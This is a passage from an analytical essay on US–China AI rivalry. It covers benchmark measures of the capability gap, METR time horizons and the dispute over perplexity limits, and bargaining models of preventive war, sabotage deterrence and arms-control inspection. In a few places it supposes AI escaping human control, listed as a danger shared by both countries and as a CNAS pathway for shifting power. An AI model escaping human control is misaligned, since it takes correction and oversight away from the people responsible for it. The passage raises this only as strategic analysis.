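Governments have limited other technologies with civilian uses, so a civilian use doesn't by itself rule out an agreement. Vaynman and Volpe argue in *Dual Use Deception* that the difficulty of an agreement depends on how easily an observer can tell the military version of a technology from the civilian one, and on how deeply the technology is integrated into the economy and the armed forces.

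Inspectors can count battleships from a distance because they are easy to tell apart from merchant ships. Nuclear plants require a closer look, since the same equipment can enrich uranium for power stations or for bombs. But these plants belong to a small, separate industry, so letting inspectors in exposes few unrelated secrets. Inspection is hardest when a technology is widely used and its military and civilian versions look alike. A light inspection will then miss cheating, while a thorough one will expose military and commercial secrets unrelated to the agreement. Vaynman and Volpe call this the "dead zone".

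They place AI there in a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*. The same model could summarize medical records or intercepted messages. To rule out military use, an inspector would have to see what the computers were doing, and perhaps the model itself. Anthropic's redactions suggest how companies would react to such inspections. The company let METR's staff see the evidence under an agreement but would not let them publish most of it, and it would surely be more cautious with inspectors from a rival state.

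Uncertainty about a rival's AI weakens two ways of keeping the peace. In Debs and Monteiro's model, the deterring state can recognize arming when it observes it. With AI, however, a rival can easily see a huge investment without being able to tell what it is for. A country would have to give up much of its civilian AI to show that it had no military program. The bargains over future strength that Chadefaux describes are also harder to make if neither side can check how much of that strength is left.

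The two states could avoid part of this problem by limiting all advanced AI, whatever its use. Inspectors would then have to find out how capable a model was, but not who used it, though they would still need access to unreleased models. Both countries would also lose civilian benefits. Vaynman and Volpe's proposal, an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies, would instead try to make military systems recognizable.

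### How large is the gap between the United States and China?

Published estimates from the second half of 2026 range from almost no gap to a very large one. ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) cites the research firm Bloomberg Intelligence, which put the performance gap at 6% in June, down from 9% in May and an average of 10 to 15% over the previous year. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave a figure of around 3%.

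By December, no Chinese model was in the top ten on a widely used index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. 祁 reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 65 points and that the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was twelfth with 47, or 28% lower. But the same Kimi model had ranked fourth in the world on the old version of the index. In late October, Artificial Analysis had changed its tests, adding harder reasoning, scientific research, real software engineering and more questions that developers can't see in advance.

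The gap probably didn't grow from 3% to 28% in two months. Much of the difference may come from the choice of test. 祁 thinks the new test is the better guide because it rewards long independent work rather than knowledge. If so, the gap was wider in the summer than the earlier figures suggested.

The gap also varies by subject. In July, a day after the 6% figure appeared, Shen (2026) reported in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, while top American models averaged 76.2%. A general worried about cyberattacks would care much more about this result than about an overall average.

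### How fast is AI improving?

METR measures AI models by their 50% time horizon, a measure introduced by Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025). They timed human experts on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then had AI models attempt them. A model's horizon is the time people typically need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. A model with a ten-hour horizon will fail at half of the tasks that take people ten hours, and it can't necessarily work for ten hours itself.

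In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that from 2019 through 2025 they doubled a little less than twice a year, which is less than fourfold annual growth. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with answers that METR can check.

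When progress is faster, the same delay leaves a larger gap in capability. Suppose China follows the American path six months later. At the older pace, its best model would have slightly more than half the horizon of the best American one. At the current pace, it would have less than a third. So the difference in what the two countries' models can do may be growing even if China is still reported to be six months behind.

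The gains are uneven across types of work. The tasks METR checks automatically are mainly in coding and mathematics, where developers can train a model by rewarding correct answers. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds an acceleration that is concentrated in programming and mathematics and may not extend to work that is harder to check. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

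### The dispute over perplexity

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues instead for comparing models by how well they predict text before developers train them for particular jobs. A model splits text into short pieces called tokens and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Its loss is the average of −log(*p*), where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so a lower figure means better prediction.

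Pachocki published these losses for OpenAI's models. The last column converts each loss into the typical probability (the geometric mean) that the model assigned to the correct token.

| OpenAI model | Loss | Typical probability given to the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| First model with groundbreaking results in mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Range in which Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | about 50% |

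Small changes in loss have come with very large changes in what models can do, and Pachocki doesn't claim to know what further changes in loss will bring. He proposes that developers agree not to go below a certain loss until they can understand and monitor AI well enough. He acknowledges that publishing the numbers shows competitors more clearly where OpenAI stands, but considers shared safety measures more urgent.

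Kaplan answered on December 4 by publishing Anthropic's curve. He welcomed the exchange but objected to basing a limit on loss. Loss covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and not reinforcement learning, the later stage in which it is rewarded for good results. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, have almost the same loss, about 0.904, yet they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index. Kaplan also warned that if developers limited only pretraining, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous.

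Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much progress a measure like this misses. Among 19 open-weight models released between January 2025 and July 2026, capability scores at a given perplexity rose about half as fast as the scores of the best open-weight models. A rival that followed only perplexity would therefore have missed roughly half the progress. Ivanov is unsure whether the same holds for the leading closed models.

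A rival also can't compare the two companies' curves directly, because each company tests its models on its own private code and splits text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 100. If the first splits the passage into 120 tokens and the second splits it into 150, their losses per token are 0.83 and 0.67. The second would seem to have passed a limit that the first is far from reaching.

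An outsider could correct for this by measuring loss per word on a shared text. Ivanov was able to make a similar correction because anyone can download open-weight models. For closed models, the developers would have to run the test themselves or let someone else do it.

### Why a lead in models is not the same as a lead in military power

None of these figures measures a state's chance of winning a war. An index score of 65 is better than 47, but it doesn't mean a country is 38% stronger, because the points depend on which tasks the testers chose and how they weighted them.

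A good model also has to become something a military can use. Rendall and colleagues note skeptics' argument that brilliant ideas still have to pass through procurement and production. A country with slightly worse models could gain more from them than its rival if it built drones faster or changed its procedures sooner. Militaries still depend on ships, trained soldiers and nuclear weapons, and many analysts doubt that AI would overturn nuclear deterrence.

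AI companies seem to get less from their models than test scores suggest. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared data from inside OpenAI and Google with time horizons (the length of tasks that models can complete) extrapolated from METR's tests. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Military work is at least as messy as commercial research, so a similar gap seems likely there. But the gap may not apply to cyberattacks, which consist largely of the kind of coding that models do best.

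A government may act on the scores anyway. In Kreps and colleagues' collection, Karl Mueller argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about AI, whether or not those beliefs are correct. If Beijing treated an 18-point gap as a measure of American military power, it could be alarmed by an advantage that American forces didn't yet have.

### Why a trend reveals more than a snapshot

A score published once reveals much less to a rival than one updated every three months, because only a trend shows which side is declining and how much time is left.

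Trends are also easier to measure. When Cotra wrote in March 2026, METR estimated one model's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a plausible range of 5.3 to 66 hours. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the horizons while allowing for errors in the human task times. One kind of error could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, because multiplying every horizon by the same amount doesn't affect the growth rate.

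The same is true of the perplexity curves. OpenAI's loss can't be compared with Anthropic's, but each company's losses over time are a fairly consistent guide to its own pace. A developer could therefore keep its exact position vague and still reveal how quickly it was progressing.

Even a well-measured trend can mislead. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that it is much easier for a model to go from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute ones than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A steady doubling time can therefore hide changes in how fast the underlying ability is growing. A trend can also change suddenly. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's pretraining loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and then fell sharply, so a forecast based on the flat period would have missed the drop.

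To know whether a lead is growing, a rival also needs two trends measured in the same way. The American and Chinese figures from 2026 don't provide that, because the tests changed just as the gap appeared to widen. 祁 asks whether the United States is ahead again because its companies happened to release new models first, or because AI is now speeding up their research. If the lead only reflects release timing, China's next models may close the gap. But if AI is speeding up American research, China is the declining state, and its position worsens with each month it waits.

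## Would a state falling behind in AI have reason to attack?

A state that is falling behind in AI would have a strong reason to attack if it expected the leader to gain near-total dominance, thought an attack could prevent this, and was willing to risk nuclear war. Analysts disagree about how likely each of these conditions is. Some think the greater danger comes later, from a leading state that already has AGI and wants to stop its rival from getting it.

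The bargaining models express the same considerations as three quantities: how far the balance of power will shift, how much the attacker would lose by attacking, and how long an attack would delay the rival. Most disagreement about AI and preventive war is over how large these quantities are.

### Weighing an attack against waiting

Suppose the lagging state thinks there is a probability D that the leader will gain dominance and use it to end the lagging state's independence. An attack would remove this danger with probability e, but would cause nuclear war with probability n. For simplicity, assume that dominance and nuclear war are equally bad, each a loss of 1, and that attacking has no other downsides.

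If the lagging state waits, its expected loss is D. If it attacks, it suffers a nuclear war with probability n. If there is no nuclear war, the attack may still fail, with probability 1 − e, and the state then faces the same danger as before. Its expected loss from attacking is therefore n + (1 − n)(1 − e)D. This is smaller than D when

n < eD / [1 − (1 − e)D].

The table shows the highest risk of nuclear war that the lagging state would accept.

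| Chance that the leader would gain and use dominance | If the attack has a 20% chance of working | If the attack has a 50% chance of working |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| 10% | 2% | 5% |
| 50% | 17% | 33% |
| 90% | 64% | 82% |

A government that sees a 50% chance of losing its independence would accept a 17% risk of nuclear war for an attack that will probably fail. A government that puts that chance at 1% would accept almost no risk, even for an attack with a much better chance of success. If nuclear war is twice as bad as being dominated, the figures in the 50% row fall to 6% and 14%, which would still be extraordinary risks.

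Whether an attack is likely to work depends on how long it would delay the leader and what the lagging state could do in that time. If the American lead is around six months, China could catch up by setting American developers back that long, provided it kept its own work going and escaped retaliation. But the delay would achieve little if China suffered similar damage in return, or if American companies soon pulled ahead again. Destroying computers would leave the leader's researchers and methods intact.

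### How far would AI shift power?

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that AI could upset the balance of power and make war between great powers more likely. They are most concerned about superintelligence, which they define as AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. They expect great powers to fear for their survival if a rival develops it alone.

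Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* explains how a small lead could turn into dominance. Once AI can do AI research by itself, the country slightly ahead may pull away quickly. It could then interfere with rivals' AI development while building an economic, industrial and eventually military advantage. In Kreps and colleagues' collection, Mueller lists four kinds of power that enthusiasts expect from AGI: weapons no other state can defend against, defenses that could stop even a large nuclear attack, explosive economic growth, and tools for manipulating a rival's political system.

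Fearon, in the same collection, doubts that AI would free any country from the threat of nuclear retaliation. He uses "AGI" loosely, so his argument covers everything from today's models to superintelligence. A state with nuclear weapons can destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea's economy is tiny and its population is 7% of that of the United States, yet its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade. The enormous American advantage in troops, warheads and wealth has not stopped North Korea from developing more nuclear weapons. On this reasoning, AI-driven growth or swarms of drones would not let a country conquer a nuclear power either.

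The leader could escape retaliation only by destroying its rival's nuclear weapons in a first strike or by intercepting nearly all of them in flight. A first strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile missiles, bombers and hidden weapons at almost the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right in an operation nobody could test in advance, so Fearon can't see how AI could reliably estimate the chance of success. The defender could make the task harder with decoys and random choices, which AI can't predict without information it has no way to get. A cyberattack might disable the systems that control the weapons, but probably only for a while, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons themselves.

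Fearon thinks a near-perfect missile defense would be even harder to achieve. A rival could use decoys, use missiles that change course unpredictably, or deliver nuclear weapons without missiles. Russia has been developing a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it worried about American missile defenses.

A declining state may have a motive for preventive war even if it doesn't expect an invasion. In Fearon's 1995 account, it attacks because it fears the bargains that a stronger rival will be able to impose. But Fearon argues that nuclear weapons limit coercion as well as invasion. He compares conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side may win even if it cares less about the result. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so a weaker state that cares more can outbid a stronger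 one. If so, AI might help the leader win disputes that its rival doesn't consider vital, but it would not let the leader take away the rival's independence.

Fearon allows for some exceptions. He has no answer to an AI that could control the minds of a country's leaders, though he considers this fanciful. He also thinks a one-sided advantage in cyberwarfare could greatly strengthen conventional forces, at least for a time. If AI made a first strike somewhat more likely to succeed, the rival would probably protect its weapons better, but until it did, each side might fear that the other was about to strike.

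Fearon remarks that nobody can usefully define something that people cannot yet imagine. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable. They add that speculating about whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power might be like gorillas pondering how humans could defeat them. This is a good reason not to set the chance of dominance at zero, but it doesn't address Fearon's specific arguments about submarines and decoys, and it gives a government no way to choose between an estimate of 1% and one of 50%. Fearon points out that if analysts may credit AI with any ability that physics allows, the only rational policy is to destroy all work on such AI everywhere at once.

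The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) argues that AGI would not automatically bring dominance. A country that built it would still have to turn it into wealth, power and influence, and might fail. The report describes five ways AGI could shift power: economic growth, influence over the world's information, new military capabilities, loss of control over the AI itself, and the political effects of all this. Only one of these is directly military, so AGI could weaken a country in ways that a nuclear arsenal doesn't prevent. But a gradual loss of markets and influence is a poor reason to risk a nuclear war.

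People who reject Fearon's argument have to accept that a state falling behind in AI might have reason to attack. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) examine the case for an American race to superintelligence, which assumes that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that states act rationally to survive. If both assumptions are true, China would see an American victory as a threat to its survival and might fight to prevent it. Katzke and Futerman add that a race would make it more likely that people lose control of AI and that liberal democracy suffers.

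Rendall and colleagues make a similar criticism of Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who urged the United States in 2024 to compete fiercely and then negotiate from a position of strength. They argue that he seemed to assume China would let the United States reach superintelligence without attacking first.

Supporters of a race who count on a huge American advantage therefore can't ignore how China might react to the prospect. But China wouldn't necessarily attack, because even a state facing a terrible threat may have no attack worth making.

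### Could the threat of sabotage keep the peace?

Hendrycks and colleagues think the possibility of attack could prevent a race. They call their proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with the mutual assured destruction that is supposed to deter nuclear powers. If one state makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance, its rivals sabotage the project, which Hendrycks and colleagues consider relatively easy. A state that expects this has little reason to make the bid, so in the best case nobody attacks.

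In Debs and Monteiro's model, a threat of attack stops a rival from arming if the attacker would rather fight than tolerate the new weapons, will probably notice the weapons program in time, and can reliably destroy it. Critics doubt that these conditions hold for AI.

Writing for the research organization RAND, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) assessed the proposal in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. According to *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, they did not find the threat credible, because neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. They also doubted that intelligence about a rival's progress would ever be reliable enough to justify starting a war, partly because there is no obvious point at which to attack. They expected AI progress to continue despite the threat, especially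 if a state thought it could reach superintelligence before its rivals acted.

Other critics question whether sabotage would be worth the risk or would work. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine a country going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless, and cite Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney's essay *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (2025) in support. They also think it unclear whether cyberattacks could stop an AI program, and contrast Hendrycks and colleagues' views on this with those of critics including David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. His *Refining MAIM* (2025) identifies changes the proposal would need to meet the conditions for deterrence.

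Delaney later collected the strongest arguments on each side. One objection is that the leader could expand its computing power in steps too small to seem worth a war. Delaney replies that deterrence can work even if the limits are somewhat vague. Russia doesn't know exactly which airspace violations would lead a NATO country to shoot down its aircraft, but the uncertainty probably makes it more careful. China could also begin with minor sabotage to show where its limits were, leaving time to negotiate before the conflict escalated.

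That reply works better for threats than for attacks. Minor sabotage would show that China was serious, but it would also warn American companies to protect their equipment before a larger attack. Delaney notes that American developers might move their work to underground data centers or spread it across many sites. But computing power is still concentrated enough to be fairly easy to damage, and moving it would take time and money, which could give China a chance to catch up.

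Delaney puts rough probabilities on the three claims that the proposal needs:

| Claim | Delaney's estimate |
|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence | 70% |
| If so, China carries out attacks that delay American AI by at least six months | 60% |
| If both are true, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war | 60% |

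Multiplying these estimates gives about a 25% chance that the threat or use of sabotage will slow AI development by at least six months. The same estimates imply a 17% chance that China imposes such a delay and the United States refuses to back down. They come from one researcher and include cyberattacks that might never lead to open war. The claims also affect one another, since China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to retaliate fiercely.

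Mueller explains that minor attacks are hard to deter because a low chance of success deters an attacker only if trying would take substantial resources or risk serious retaliation. A state that can attack with few resources and hide its responsibility may try even when it expects to fail. But sabotage small enough to hide will usually do less damage, so an attacker has to choose between a covert attack that delays its rival only briefly and an open one that might delay it longer but could start a war between nuclear powers.

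Retaliating in kind may not be much of a threat either, because the lagging state has less AI to lose. Mueller compares this to a chess player who gives up a rook to take the opponent's queen. The leader would have to threaten something other than the lagging state's AI program, and the lagging state might doubt that the leader would escalate that way in response to sabotage.

Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, is less hopeful than Hendrycks and colleagues that the threat alone would be enough. Root begins with a one-round game in which the United States and China would both grow fastest if they cooperated. But each does better by sabotaging the other, whatever the other does, so both commit sabotage. Adding powerful new weapons or the possibility of preemptive strikes makes the situation less stable. Repeating the game also makes it worse,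 although repetition often helps people cooperate. Cooperation may become attractive once the game includes dangers both countries share, such as losing control of AI or letting others misuse it. These results depend on the payoffs Root assigns, including each country's gain from sabotage, which is one of the main points in dispute.

Attacking an enemy's AI facilities would add much less harm in a war that had already begun for another reason, because most of the harm from fighting would already have happened or be unavoidable. In March 2026, for example, Iran bombed Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its conflict with the United States. Delaney thinks Chinese attacks on American AI facilities would seem less outlandish if the two countries were already fighting over Taiwan. Rendall and colleagues add that an AI race could make such a war more likely, because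 a large share of the world's advanced chips comes from Taiwan.

Rendall and colleagues also accept that a state might risk nuclear war to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, and cite the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. The United States did run a serious risk of war then, but President Kennedy chose a naval blockade over an attack and then made a deal with the Soviet Union. The crisis is therefore better evidence that a frightened nuclear power will take risks than that it will strike first.

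### Why the leader may be the likelier attacker

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) examine both the country that is behind and the one that is ahead. They define AGI as AI that can match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks, and ask what the political consequences would be if rapid progress toward it continued.

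The study's framework, which Clark (2025) quotes in *Import AI 430*, has four variables: the expected shift in power, the effectiveness of different kinds of preventive attack, the costs of attacking, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. "Conflict" here includes both war and extreme demands that the rival might make once it is stronger. A state that expects a powerful rival to leave it alone has little reason to attack, even if the costs of attacking are low.

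Burdette and Demelash apply the framework to three scenarios in which pressure for preventive action might lead to war. They conclude that war is unlikely, but they think a preventive war is more likely to begin as an attempt to preserve a monopoly on AGI than as an attempt to prevent one. The later version of their study, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, still calls war unlikely but compares preventive attacks in general, which could include attacks that do not grow into a war.

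In a war to preserve a monopoly, the attacker is the leading state. Once the leader has AGI and its rival is close to getting it, the leader expects to lose its advantage. That makes it the declining state, as the United States was during its nuclear monopoly of 1945–1949.

A state with a monopoly on AGI would know better what was at stake than a state that was still behind, because it could see what AGI does. The lagging state has to decide whether to attack based on a forecast about AI that nobody has built, and its leaders may dismiss the forecast as science fiction. The monopolist's new capabilities might also make an attack easier, and its target might be more vulnerable. Mueller thinks the American AI industry is already hard to attack effectively because it is large and diverse, while he describes China's as more centrally controlled.

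The earlier example based on Bas and Coe's model shows how the value of a monopoly affects the decision to attack. In that example, a state has an 80% chance of winning a war while it alone has a new weapon, and it attacks once it thinks its rival has more than a 17% chance of acquiring the weapon in the next period. If the monopoly gives it a 95% chance of winning and everything else stays the same, the threshold for attacking falls to about 5%. A more powerful monopoly is worth more to its owner and makes the war look easier to win.

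But China would still have nuclear weapons, and Fearon's argument would apply to an attack by the leader too. Unless AGI could neutralize those weapons, attacking China would remain extremely dangerous and the monopoly would be worth less than enthusiasts expect. If it could, the leader could attack much more safely, but China would then have a stronger reason to act before the United States reached AGI. The United States also let the Soviet Union end the American nuclear monopoly without a war, which is another reason to doubt that it would attack China.

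The speed and permanence of the change affect both kinds of attack. In passages Clark quotes, Burdette and Demelash think preventive attack is most likely if leaders believe that AGI will cause explosive growth and decisive military advantages. The danger is greater if leaders also expect rapid change and a lasting advantage for the first country. If AI spreads slowly through economies and armed forces, a state that is behind may expect to catch up and see no need to fight.

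Delaney argues that a sudden jump in AI capabilities could take China by surprise and leave it too little time to attack, while very slow progress might never give the United States a decisive advantage. China would be most likely to notice the danger and still have time to respond if the change took between several months and a few years.

Burdette and Demelash suggest making attacks less effective by building spare capacity and spreading AI development across many well-protected sites. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also recommend making the American AI industry more resilient. They would rather the United States focus on avoiding disaster on the way to AGI than on getting there first. In the example at the start of this section, such measures would make an attack less likely to work, so the lagging state would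 accept less risk to carry one out.

The threat of sabotage can't restrain a leader whose program is impossible to damage. Delaney therefore suggests that people who want this threat to restrain both countries would want data centers in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people, and security loose enough for rivals to see what was happening. Mueller notes that a state can't both protect itself as well as possible and reassure its rival by staying vulnerable.

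### What American and Chinese leaders seem to believe

Mueller's point that leaders' beliefs about AI matter more than the facts also applies to the example, because D is only the lagging state's estimate. Even if Fearon is right that AI can't overcome nuclear deterrence, Chinese leaders could still have a rational reason to attack if they think there is a 50% chance that it will.

RAND exercises give some evidence that beliefs about AGI affect the policies people recommend. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots. Participants first read intelligence reports that China's Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion trying to reach AGI within 12 months. They then learned that a leading American company had asked for government support, claiming it had already reached AGI. They had to recommend a response for the president.

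Participants who thought AGI would give the first country to develop it a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, even if it required bypassing the government's usual procedures. This judgment also affected how seriously they considered options that might help American AI but destabilize relations with China. Participants who worried more about falling behind China than about dangers to humanity favored speeding up American progress or hindering China's. Those who emphasized safety were more willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with China.

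The pattern fits Burdette and Demelash's view that expecting a lasting first-mover advantage makes attacks more likely. But the organizers did not assign beliefs at random, so participants who already preferred tough policies toward China may also have been more inclined to believe in such an advantage. Recommending an aggressive policy in an exercise is also much easier than ordering a real one.

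Some Americans who influence policy describe AI as a contest with a single winner. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump: "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* reports that national security circles see the competition as a sprint to AGI that will end within a few years. Its author disagrees and expects a marathon in which what matters is how widely each country uses AI. A state that holds this view has much less reason to attack preventively, because it would expect to have time to recover after falling behind early.

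At least one American analyst wants the government to study the option of attacking. Jacob Stokes, a former White House official who wrote the CNAS report, proposes that it consider how to stop China from reaching AGI first. The options range from diplomacy and espionage to strikes on Chinese data centers, which Stokes acknowledges could lead to a general war. The worry is that a surprise Chinese breakthrough could end the American lead, so the proposal is meant for a leading state that fears decline. However, Stokes no longer works for the government, and his proposal stops short of recommending an attack.

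American policy has been less consistent than talk of a race suggests. Rendall and colleagues point out that the United States repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports, for example by allowing some sales of Nvidia's powerful H200 chips to China. A government convinced that its survival depended on reaching superintelligence first would be unlikely to let its rival buy chips that could help build it.

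China's leaders show less sign of such a belief. Rendall and colleagues see no clear public evidence that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concluded that people associated with the United States had created and promoted almost all of the story that China is in such a race. Delaney thinks influential people in China are more likely than their American counterparts to doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence.

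Mueller suggests that China may even be content to let the United States reach AGI first. China could copy American advances and hope to put them to better use. Chinese leaders might also doubt that the American government could control an AGI that a private company had built. If so, an attack would be self-defeating, because it would interrupt the research they hoped to copy.

Chinese views may be changing, though. Rendall and colleagues also cite an October 2025 NBC News report by Jared Perlo, *China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence*. If Chinese leaders come to take very powerful AI more seriously, they will be less likely to ignore an American lead. But a government that fears losing control of AI more than it fears American power has a reason to want limits on AI in every country, including its own. The same fear could strengthen the case for an attack, because an American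 superintelligence that escaped human control would be as dangerous to China as one that obeyed American orders.

Public statements are weak evidence of what either government would do, because a state that was racing in secret or planning an attack would have good reason to sound relaxed. Still, the available evidence suggests that belief in a winner-take-all contest is more common in the United States, which is ahead. This is consistent with Burdette and Demelash's warning about a leader defending its monopoly.

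American claims could also persuade Chinese leaders to share that belief. Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel compelled to race if the story of an AI race becomes widely accepted. Mueller advises the American government not to exaggerate what AGI could do for its military power, but expects the government to influence perceptions less than technology companies, which can raise more money by promising dramatic results.

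## What can a leading state reveal or promise without provoking an attack?

Publishing what its AI can do today is usually less risky for a leading state than forecasting how far ahead it will get. Even accurate news of a growing lead can alarm a rival, and the leader's promise to behave well later is hard to believe because the leader will be stronger by then. To make such news safe, the leader usually has to slow its growth, share what it gains, or give up some of its ability to use its power against others.

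### Would faster and more visible progress calm rivals?

In Kreps and colleagues' collection, Sarah Kreps argues that the most dangerous period is before AGI arrives, when governments can't tell what their rivals have or intend. Each side may assume the worst and arm itself, and one may decide to strike before the other gets stronger. Her example is the early Cold War, from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union were deeply unsure about each other and went through repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Kreps concludes that moving to AGI quickly and visibly would be safer than moving slowly and secretly.

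Kreps defines AGI as a system that can reason, learn and plan on its own across many fields, and expects it in 15 to 30 years. She assumes that governments and competing companies can track each other's progress through published tests, developers' computing use, and descriptions of new models, even if the methods stay secret. She thinks AGI will matter most as a forecasting tool. Governments could use it to simulate how sanctions or a blockade might escalate, and rivals whose simulations produced similar results would be less likely to misread each other.

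All of this would help with an information problem, but not with a commitment problem. In the earlier example with an uncertain forecast, the declining state had thought a large shift unlikely, and accurate news raised the chance of war from zero to 30%. A very good forecasting tool could likewise make war more likely by showing Chinese leaders how much bargaining power they were about to lose.

A faster power shift also leaves less time for concessions. The earlier example assumed a ten-year shift, with next year's prize valued at 90% of this year's. An attack was worth 7 to the declining state, and the best possible peace was worth slightly more because the rising state could give up the whole prize for ten years. If the same shift took one year, an attack would still be worth 7, but the best peace would be worth only 4.6. An extremely sudden jump might leave the rival no time to attack,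 but that safety depends on surprise, and Kreps wants progress to be visible.

Her argument works best if the two countries are nearly level and likely to stay that way, because openness would then show each of them that it had little to fear. She also admits that openness may be one-sided and that a state that discloses its progress alone may lose an advantage, so she suggests small steps that each side can verify.

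In 2026, AI improved faster than before, yet published estimates of the gap between American and Chinese models still differed widely. This weakens the link she draws between faster progress and a clearer view of the gap.

Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher writing in the same collection, thinks speed itself is the danger, because developers who fear losing a race take less care. He notes that companies sometimes used to hold a finished model for many months before releasing it, but by 2025 they typically gave outside testers a few days to a few weeks. The safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all allowed the company to relax its safeguards if competitors did.

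Governments would also have less time to prepare than they did in the Cold War. The rivals then needed many years to develop ideas such as mutual deterrence and to build channels for talking in a crisis, while Brundage expects that AI could change the strategic situation within weeks or months. Military AI systems might also react to each other so quickly that a war began before leaders understood what was happening, much as automated trading contributed to the 2010 stock market "flash crash".

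Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027, computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. Forecasts from late 2026 are much closer to this than to Kreps's 15 to 30 years. But Brundage objects to faster AI progress, not to openness. He wants developers to give notice of major releases, exchange visits and do joint research on safety. A government can support all of that without trying to speed up AI progress.

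### When openness helps an attacker

A state could prove that it was keeping an agreement by letting its rival inspect anything the rival chose. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) explains why states so often refuse such inspections. Inspectors who confirm that a military base contains no banned weapons may also learn how to attack the base, so access thorough enough to prove compliance can make the inspected state easier to defeat.

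In their model, one state can arm, and the other can attack, build up its own forces or offer a deal. Under the deal, the first state doesn't arm and gets better terms in return. If it cheats, its program succeeds in any period with probability λ. If the program has not yet succeeded, the other state detects it with probability τ. The first state keeps the deal if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k.

S is the total the two states save by having a deal, which is also the most the other state can offer as a reward. G is how much better off the first state would be with its new weapons than if the other state had caught and punished it. k is the cost of investing for one period, and δ is again the weight on the next period. The left side is the reward a cheater can expect to lose, because the deal ends if the new weapons appear or the other state discovers the program. The right side is what the cheater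 can expect to gain.

Suppose δ is 0.9, S is 1, G is 3 and k is 0.09. If a program has a 20% chance of succeeding in each period, a deal requires the other state to have at least a 38% chance of detecting an unfinished program. If the chance of success is 30%, the required chance of detection rises to about 71%. Suppose also that any inspection with more than a 60% chance of detecting a program would reveal so much that the inspecting state would rather attack than keep the deal. A deal is then possible for the slower program but not for the faster one.

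Coe and Vaynman prove that if openness carried no military risk, some level of monitoring would always make a deal possible, however tempting the weapons were. This adds to Debs and Monteiro's result that poor information about arming can cause war. A state could often provide better information by opening up, but it stays closed because its rival can't promise not to exploit what the inspectors see. A commitment problem can therefore prevent states from solving an information problem.

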